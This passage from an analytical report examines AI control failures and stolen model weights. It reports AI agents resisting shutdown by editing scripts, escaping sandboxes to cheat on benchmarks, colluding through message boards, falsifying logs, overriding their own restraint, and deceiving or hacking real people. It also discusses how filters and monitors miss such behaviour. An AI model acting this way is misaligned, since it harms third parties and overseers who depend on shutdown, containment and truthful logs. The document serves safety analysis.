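Concordia AI's comparison is easier to interpret because it was designed to test one model with and without guardrails, Concordia's term for system-level safeguards. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, paid a fee agreed in advance, and had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the August 2026 version of V4 Pro through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and read its answers but not inspect its internal activity.

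With guardrails, V4 Pro still rewrote the script in 12 percent of "relevant cases", down from 40 percent. The guardrails probably account for most of that drop. The percentages are not shares of all runs, so they don't measure how likely V4 Pro is to interfere with a shutdown in ordinary use.

"Guardrails" can mean several mechanisms. One might block the command that changes the script, and another might add an instruction that makes the model less likely to try. Either would leave the off switch working. A filter that checks only the text an agent sends back might not protect the switch. The agent could change the script and report the change, and the filter could remove that report, so the operator would see no sign that the off switch was broken. Testers can rule this out by inspecting the script after each run instead of relying on what the model wrote.

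Someone running V4 Pro on their own machines can still cut the power, and Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself elsewhere. The greater danger is that an operator relies on a shutdown script that the agent can edit. Keeping the script on a machine the agent cannot reach avoids this and takes no rare skill, but the operator has to know the problem exists.

Sometimes an instruction is enough to control a model. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a newer and smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. This control method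 takes one sentence, which anyone holding the weights could copy into the model's standing instructions.

But V4.1 Flash did not obey every such instruction. During another long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with that program. Fangcun's researchers thought that the model's drive to finish a job could still outweigh its caution.

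Instructions and trained-in safeguards are also weaker against someone trying to defeat them. When Concordia attacked V4 Pro with jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

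A malicious holder would leave the guardrails off. Honest companies have more reason to worry, and Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) says the results raise questions for companies that prefer to host their own models. A company that does so to keep its data in-house may not realise that it has given up a layer of protection. Its customers could jailbreak the model, or an outsider could hide instructions in a document that the model reads. Concordia found V4 Pro less capable of dangerous work than the best open-weight models, but warned that a less capable model can still be risky to deploy if its safeguards fail easily.

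### When a model recognises the test

V4 Pro often showed signs of knowing that Concordia was testing it, particularly in the shutdown tests and the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, so Concordia advises caution about those results. Fangcun had the same problem with V4.1 Flash. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 40 percent figure is too low for ordinary use. It could also be too high, because a model that thinks the situation is fictional may resist shutdown if the story seems to call for it.

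Test recognition also makes it harder to judge whether DeepSeek's models are becoming safer. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April one. Shortly before the August version existed, Agarwal used V4 Pro for comparison in the K3 audit. In Agentic Misalignment-style blackmail scenarios, it chose blackmail in 98 percent of runs and called the scenario a test in only 1 percent of responses. The August version often recognised tests of this kind, so some of the improvement could come from recognising tests, although Agarwal and Concordia may have counted recognition differently. DeepSeek may well have improved the model's behaviour too.

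Holders can partly get around this by monitoring what the model does in real work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

### The dispute over K3 and a test sandbox

A sandbox protects people only if someone has closed it off properly. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security said that K3 had escaped one during a test of its skill at defending computer systems. K3 reached the internet and downloaded the test's official files from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It searched them for the solutions instead of working out its own. It did not attack anyone. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute.

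The two sides disagreed about who was to blame and what the incident revealed about K3. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) quotes statements that both gave to Wired. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the company had found "a leak in the sandbox", but that K3 had taken advantage of it, and that this suggested K3 lacked internal guardrails. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible". It said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that the institute had published detailed guidance on this. Frontier replied that it had not intentionally allowed internet access.

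Part of the argument was about what testing software should do by default. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* that Frontier believed it was using the default settings for this kind of test. Frontier wants such software to block outside connections unless the tester permits them. The institute prefers to let testers choose, because some of its own tests deliberately give models internet access.

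Frontier ran the test, though some news reports made the incident sound like a failure in a British government test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the sandbox as the institute's. The Next Web (2026) attributes the open connection to a misconfiguration. Whether "escape" is the right word depends partly on whether Frontier had told K3 to stay offline. If it had, K3 disobeyed its instructions, but if Frontier had relied on the network settings alone, K3 used a connection that nobody had closed or forbidden.

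Singer's conclusion about K3 goes further than the evidence. Frontier would have had to test American models in the same sandbox to show that K3 had weaker internal restraints than they did. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* reports that Frontier's researchers warned that other strong models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut. The UK institute had also reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

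Singer also told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model". In the governments' tests, K3 complied with requests to hack, but the best American models were much better at hacking.

Frontier's staff are security professionals, and they still started K3 without knowing that the connection was open. The know-how they needed was already public in the institute's guidance. Trying to open a website from inside the sandbox before the test would probably have exposed the fault. The institute's own expertise had not prevented agents in its tests from acting against real people online in July.

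Frontier could tell that K3 had cheated because it knew how K3 was supposed to solve the tasks. But a company that gives an agent ordinary work often doesn't know how the agent should get its results. If the company checks only whether the results are correct, an agent that left its sandbox to find them will appear to have done the job well.

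## When experts lost control: OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026

Frontier Security had trouble with a model that another company had trained, but in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of models it had trained itself. During a test of hacking skill, its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive and hack real people online. When we ask what control know-how other holders of model weights lack, we assume that developers have it. These failures are a good test of that assumption because few organisations have more experience of running strong models than OpenAI and AISI.

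### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox without direct internet access, though agents could fetch software packages from an internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet on 8 July. They found already public credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

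OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they began leaving messages for one another on the package server. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

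Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, but the agents still rarely gave up, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with one another were from this group. Many agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to reject it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this kind of cheating, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

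Some agents refused to take part in the attack, while others wrote in their reasoning that it was unauthorised and then joined it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Safety training had apparently left some restraint in the weights, but a message from an agent it did not know could lead an agent to override it.

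### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had received several warnings by 16 July, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. That day, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
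|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the package server, which had crashed | Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
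| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The agents had saved Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and named its own models publicly the next day |

The alert on 19 July came eight days after the break-in began and concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own network. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in the attackers' traces.

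OpenAI already had better protections than the ones it used on this test. It had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products, the second model that reviews risky actions, or the monitors that read a model's reasoning. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this result probably overstates what the monitors it had in July would have caught.

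OpenAI therefore had much of the know-how it needed to keep control but was not applying it, much as the Bhopal plant had a refrigeration system that its managers had switched off. The rest was new even to OpenAI, which had not expected separate agents to organise themselves through a package server. Staff who saw signs of this did not understand what they meant.

This account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. METR did not examine how the company had detected or handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The two also reported different findings about the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read, while METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the records it examined. They may have meant different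 records, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who has only one set of logs and assumes it is accurate.

OpenAI's response took considerable resources. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the prototype's family of models and had locked away the weights. On 29 July, however, it found another version still running. It then paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during this kind of training or testing.

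### How AISI lost control of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they did not have to break out of a sandbox to get online. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

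| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in 21 percent of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent accounted for most of the activity and left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The table is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 could behave this way, but much weaker evidence of how often it would.

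In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

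On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

That was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Its general security monitoring detected the agent only because the agent had sent traffic through an anonymity network, which looked suspicious. A less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer.

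Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because the need for this instruction had not been clear with earlier models. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

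In this last failure, the institute's staff relied on their knowledge of how earlier models behaved, but the new model behaved differently. Control know-how can go out of date with each new model, so a holder who carefully copied the institute's June practices would have copied the mistake too.

AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests, and staff must now justify it. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Anthropic also paused some outside hacking tests and tightened containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that in October Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe.

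### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

That search missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, while assembling records for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search found no further case as serious as the four already known.

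All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, and did so only because it had kept the records and had reason to reread them. Its ability to search hundreds of millions of records is unusual, but a small holder of model weights would have far fewer to search. It is harder to keep records in the first place and to suspect a problem.

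### How closely the tests resemble a copied model

AISI says that its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses these models and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that believed it was in an exercise might have treated the maintainer as a fictional character. OpenAI similarly attributes its incident to a rare combination of events.

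But someone who runs a copied model starts with much the same protections as these testers had, because only the trained-in safeguards come with the weights. The testers removed some protections on purpose for a few days, while a thief would lack them from the start and might not know which ones mattered.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let some of them work for much longer than its products allow, and gave some of them tasks that may have had no solution. Few holders could afford to run so many agents for so long, and a single agent summarising documents has little need to attack anyone. A criminal's use of an agent to break into a well-defended company may be closer to OpenAI's test, because that task could also be impossible by the expected route.

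A holder could also copy one of the easier remedies by writing standing instructions like those OpenAI left out. The Chinese tests of DeepSeek's model used a single sentence about shutdown in this way. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that such instructions would help a great deal, although the result is preliminary and comes from the same kind of test that caused the incident. A model whose refusals have already been removed might follow them less reliably.

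### What the experts could do after the failure

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all failed to keep their agents within bounds, so an ordinary holder of model weights may be at less of a disadvantage in preventing such failures than one would expect. The experts' advantage was greater once something had gone wrong, because both OpenAI and AISI had security staff on duty who received the alerts. This was not enough at OpenAI, where on-call staff saw agents probing the network in June and let the test continue. The company has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run. AISI's staff stopped everything at once, which interrupted their own research. A company whose business depends on an agent might hesitate longer.

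The experts also knew which organisations to contact. OpenAI found that credentials its agents had saved matched those Hugging Face had already replaced, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI then reported the flaws in the package server to its maker. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement and later updates that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

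An honest company that runs an open-weight model can do most of this too, though it may take longer to reach the right people. A thief could not contact a victim without drawing attention to the theft, and could not expect the goodwill OpenAI received. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

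Losing control of an agent could also expose a thief who had been careful to stay hidden. OpenAI's agents left the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records, and one copied private data into a public dataset. AISI's agents posted messages that anyone could read. A gang whose agent behaved like this might be easier to catch, but the break-in would already have harmed other people.

Hugging Face's response shows that someone who holds a model's weights can sometimes do better than the developer, even without the developer's help. The company needed an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Commercial models refused because their filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, another developer's open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take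 days. It used the model to study records, so it had little need for the controls that an agent with internet access requires.

### Repairs that an old copy does not receive

After the July incidents, the developers could also change the models themselves. OpenAI is adding training that rewards models for reporting that a task is impossible, or stopping safely, instead of looking for a way around the rules. It is also teaching models not to trust instructions from unknown agents.

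Anthropic has reported measurements from later models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the November release of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the models could find credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used them in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. In a separate simulation, according to eWeek, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent.

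These figures do not isolate the effect of retraining, because Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5 in other ways too. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Not every aspect of behaviour improved with each version. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and an outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

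Agents need containment even at the better rate. If an agent met ten such opportunities and treated each independently, the chance that it would take at least one is 1 − 0.61^10, or more than 99 percent, for Mythos 5 and 1 − 0.969^10, or about 27 percent, for Mythos 5.2. Real work may present these opportunities less often than Anthropic's scenarios do, but an agent may also run for months.

Anyone who had copied the weights of Mythos 5 would still have the model that scored 39 percent. Anthropic can retire the old version on its own service, but it cannot fix a copy on someone else's machine. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, because honest users can download and install an improved version if the developer publishes one and they learn about it. Holders could also retrain an old copy themselves, but they would need realistic scenarios, a reliable way to grade the model's actions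 and enough skill to avoid damaging its other abilities. Developers can use records of their own incidents for this training, but a holder might have no such records until its own copy had caused incidents.

A criminal might not want Anthropic's repair, because an agent that uses any credentials it finds is useful for breaking into other people's networks. The behaviour becomes a problem for the criminal only when the agent uses the criminal's own credentials. For a government or company that had stolen Mythos 5 to do ordinary work, the behaviour would remain a risk, and the simplest way to get the repair would be to steal the newer model as well.

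## A stolen frontier model: what the thief could and could not do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No theft of a leading developer's finished model appears to have come to light since then. What a thief could do with one therefore has to be inferred from the experience of legitimate holders and from what thieves are likely to want. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. The Safety Report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

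### The public record up to December 2026

The closest known case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In November 2026 the company said intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

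Fireworks had two breaches in October, and news accounts differ on which one exposed the models. Claims Journal links the exposure to the breach early in the month. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) points to the later one, on 24 October, since Fireworks' first notice had reported no access to customers' models. It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. Part of a file may be useless to the intruders, while a model that a customer was still training may run but perform worse than the finished version. Nobody has reported that the intruders used any of these models.

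The intruders may not have been looking for weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes them as a well-known criminal group that wanted money. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that they wanted stolen access to AI models, which criminals resell while the victim pays for the computing. 林 cites Google research that puts the cost of such fraud at up to $100,000 a day.

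Another case from the same month concerns know-how more than weights, because the alleged target was conversations among a developer's staff, which a copy of the weights does not include. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. The company said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The criminal complaint does not explain what the recordings were for, and the accusation is unproven.

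### How large the remaining obstacles are

Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND and worked on its 2024 study of weight security, thinks a thief would have little left to do. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while producing 1,000 tokens with a trained model usually cost less than half a cent. The thief might have to find out the model's exact architecture and would need some understanding of machine learning, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" beside the work of producing the weights.

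*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, makes the stronger claim that access to a model's weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". RAND's own study, as quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says more cautiously that the weights could give a malicious actor full use of a model at a tiny fraction of the training cost "in some (though not all) cases".

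The equivalence holds best for the thief *Certified Safe* describes, a foreign state with plenty of money, and only on the day of the theft, because an organisation that trained a model can also repair it and train a better one, which a thief may not be able to do. Nevo's comparison is sound, but an obstacle that costs little to overcome compared with a $100 million training run can still stop a particular thief. For example, a few engineers who can run a large model across many chips cost very little by that standard, but a gang without them cannot run the model.

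An undocumented architecture could be a larger obstacle than Nevo suggests. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that a thief with only the weights might need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. The range is wide because the work depends on how many of the model's features are new. The thief could adapt public serving software if the model was built much like published ones, but would have to reinvent any unpublished features. The participant added that outsiders had needed considerable effort to run Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, properly, even with a paper and some faulty code to work from.

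These are guesses by forum users. Several people in the discussion also thought the question was unrealistic, because a thief who could reach the weights could probably also take at least part of the code. That would remove most of the uncertainty about the architecture. But the code might be written for chips or internal services that the thief does not have, and adapting it could introduce faults that raise no errors, like those that made most of Kimi K2's tool calls fail.

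### What it costs to run a stolen model

Nevo's case also depends on running costs staying far below training costs. The best early estimate of the two comes from Ben Cottier's 2022 study of models similar to GPT-3, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier estimated that the largest viable deployment of such a model would need about $2.6 million of computing, or 20 percent of the computing cost of developing it (90 percent confidence interval, 10 to 68 percent).

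| Use of a GPT-3-sized model | Computing cost | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write 150 million words in one day | $240 | One excellent computer science graduate, after three months of work |
| Write as much as 1% of all tweets for a year | $160,000 | Five software developers and five machine-learning engineers |
| Make a million programmers 1 to 10% more productive | $2 million | 15 software developers and five machine-learning engineers |

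Cottier concluded that hundreds to thousands of people could already run a GPT-3-like model alone, whereas only well-funded companies and their partners had developed one. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They rest largely on BLOOM, a documented model that anyone could download, and Cottier left theft and leaks out of the study. Companies have also found far larger uses for AI than any in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, although that covers both training and serving customers.

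The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that running costs could rise enough to make stealing weights much less worthwhile. Developers can improve a model through more training, which a thief gets free, or through more computing on each answer, which the thief has to pay for. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while computing per answer grows 100-fold. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that a tenfold increase in computing per answer is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training. The 100-fold increase would then be worth about 25 times as much training (10^(2 × 0.7)).

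Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a model, and running it for 100 million tasks costs $20 million, the same ratio as in Cottier's estimate. The developer could improve the model with Ord's 100-fold increase in inference, or get the same improvement from 25 times as much training.

| Version of the model | Cost to develop | Cost of 100 million tasks | Share of the total that theft saves |
|---|---|---|---|
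| Original | $100 million | $20 million | 83% |
| Improved by 100 times as much inference | $100 million | $2 billion | 5% |
| Improved by 25 times as much training | $2.5 billion | $20 million | 99% |

Both improved versions are equally capable, but a thief who wanted to use one on this scale would save $2.5 billion by stealing the heavily trained version and only $100 million by stealing the other. A model that needed so much more training would probably be larger and cost more to run, but even if it cost five times as much, theft would still save 96 percent. Ord adds that the cost of matching a GPT-4-level model has fallen about fourfold each year. At that rate, the $100 million saving would shrink to about $6 million in two years.

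Ord makes clear that the argument applies only to thieves who want to use the model heavily. A thief who needed the model for 1,000 tasks would pay $20,000 instead of $200, which is still trivial compared with the cost of developing the model. Nevo worries most about this kind of thief, who wants the model for one terrible purpose and doesn't care if a better one appears a few months later.

Training may also keep growing, or developers may use the extra inference during training, which would reverse the effect. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and its developers trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured. The network could then pick better moves without the search, which also improved the next round of searching. A developer that trained a language model this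 way would pay for the heavy inference and store the result in the weights, so a thief could get the benefit without paying for that inference.

### A criminal group

Few criminals need their own copy of a leading model. Stolen access of the kind the Fireworks intruders reportedly wanted comes with working software, enough hardware and staff who fix faults, all of which someone else pays for. However, the developer's filters still apply, and the developer can close the account. A gang that wants help the filters would block can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, without committing a theft that would bring intelligence agencies after it.

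A gang that stole an unreleased model would have trouble getting it to run well. LLaMA's early users helped one another in public, but the gang could not post questions about an unreleased model without exposing itself. It could hire some help, and Cottier's estimates suggest that one good graduate was enough for modest use of a documented model in 2022. An undocumented model split across many chips would take more skill, and Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that secret groups tend to choose loyal people over competent ones. The gang could rent enough hardware to run a few copies, though the provider might become suspicious.

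All of this would become easier if the thieves published the weights, because other people would then work out how to run the model, as they did with LLaMA. The thieves would, however, lose exclusive use of it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee suggests that activists who believe in open AI might publish stolen weights on principle, but thinks this very unlikely.

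A gang would also struggle to notice misbehaviour. It would judge an agent by the money it brought in, so an agent that earned money while also breaking into systems the gang had never chosen would seem to be working well. Even OpenAI's security staff did not stop its agents before the Hugging Face breach, although warning signs had appeared weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

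### A company

An AI company that stole a rival's model would have most of what a gang lacks, including staff who run large models every day and the necessary chips, whether owned or rented. Its engineers would probably recognise much of the architecture. Comparing the model with their own would help them notice if it was running badly.

Selling the model to the public would be risky. A developer could probably recognise its own model, and Banerjee mentions that it might train the model to respond to a secret phrase that identifies it. A thief would also struggle to undercut a developer that runs its models on a much larger scale. The company would learn little from the weights about how its rival had trained the model, since they store only the result of the training. It would gain most by using the model privately, for instance to write code or help with research.

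Secrecy would weaken the company's advantages. Every engineer who worked on the model could report the theft, so managers would want to involve as few people as possible. They might well leave out the safety staff, who could object and whose work would not seem urgent. The company would also be tempted to delete its logs because they would be evidence of a crime, even though it would need them to discover that an agent had misbehaved. Anthropic found its overlooked January incident in logs like these.

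A company outside the AI industry would face the same legal risk without having the skilled staff, so it would do better to pay for access to the model.

### A state

States have the strongest reason to steal an unreleased model. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times faster. A country behind in AI could use a copy to catch up, perhaps before the developer had sold the model to anyone. Nevo thinks theft might put a state years ahead of where it would otherwise be. If so, the state would gain even if the developer had a better model within months.

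The thief could use this advantage fully only with a great deal of hardware. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If a developer could run 1 million copies, a state with 1 percent as many chips could run 10,000. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference, the state could run only 100 and the developer 10,000. One hundred tireless researchers would still be valuable, but they would be competing with the developer's much larger number, and they would also need chips for their experiments. States differ greatly in computing infrastructure, and Banerjee uses Russia as an example of one that lacks enough to serve a stolen model widely.

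A state could assign good engineers to the work and give them time, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb. It could also threaten them into silence, which a company cannot. But Soviet biological weapons programmes were slow partly because scientists could hardly talk to one another, and an AI project run by an intelligence service might have the same trouble. For example, the engineers who knew how to fix the serving software might not be allowed to know which model it ran.

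Misbehaviour would be harder to notice in an unreleased model than in one on sale. Developers' reports and outside testers' studies publicly describe a released model's faults. An unreleased model may have no such documentation, and its developer may not yet have found its worst faults, so the state would have to find them itself. It could test the model on an isolated network, and some government laboratories have long experience of isolating secret systems. This would help to stop an agent from reaching outside computers, but it would not show whether the agent was doing its research honestly. If a stolen research agent cheated on tasks it could not solve, as OpenAI's agents did, and the state's scientists were less skilled at the work than the model, they might spend months building on false results.

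### Would a thief be more reckless than the developer?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to use their models safely. A developer whose agent causes harm may lose customers and have to pay damages, whereas a thief has no customers and has already broken the law.

Thieves have their own reasons to want an obedient model. An agent works on its operator's machines, so the operator is often the first to suffer if it misbehaves. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. An agent that behaved the same way could expose a gang's accounts or a state's other secrets. A conspicuous attack could also reveal the theft. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm a state diplomatically, and that the state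 might get only one chance to steal a model before developers improved their security. The developer may also have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, so a thief has good reason to test a stolen model before trusting it.

Waltz expected similar self-interest to make new nuclear states careful, while Sagan doubted that organisations would act on it. Even a fully rational thief would guard only against its own losses. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an agent will cause a serious incident, which would cost the thief $1 million and other people $99 million. Monitoring that would prevent the incident costs $100,000. It would save the thief an average of only $50,000 (0.05 × $1 million), so the thief would not buy it, even though it would save everyone combined an average of $5 million. A developer that expected to lose the same $1 million and pay for even a tenth of the harm to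 others would save an average of about $545,000, so it would buy the monitoring.

A gang that can hide comes closest to this example. A state has more to lose from retaliation, so it would have to take more of the harm into account. It might even be more patient than the developer, because commercial pressure pushes developers to release models quickly, while a state that wanted a model only for its own laboratories would have no launch date to meet.

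A state that stole a model would still have reasons to hurry. A stolen model loses much of its strategic value as newer ones appear, and Banerjee points out that open-weight models may be only months behind it. Precautions also use scarce hardware. If monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed, as it did at OpenAI, a state with enough chips for 1,200 copies could run only 1,000, and officials who had stolen the model to win a race might resent giving up the other 200.

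An actor can want an obedient model without knowing how to get one, as OpenAI found in July 2026. A cautious thief could avoid much of the danger by giving the stolen model no tools and using it only to answer questions. But then the model could not run experiments or work alone for days, which is much of what would make an unreleased model worth stealing.

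## Whether the missing know-how can be rebuilt or shared

An actor who has a model's weights but not the developer's know-how for controlling it could rebuild that know-how, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, or get it from people who already have it. Developers and governments may instead restrict who can obtain strong models if they think both routes would take too long.

### AI agents that repaired known faults

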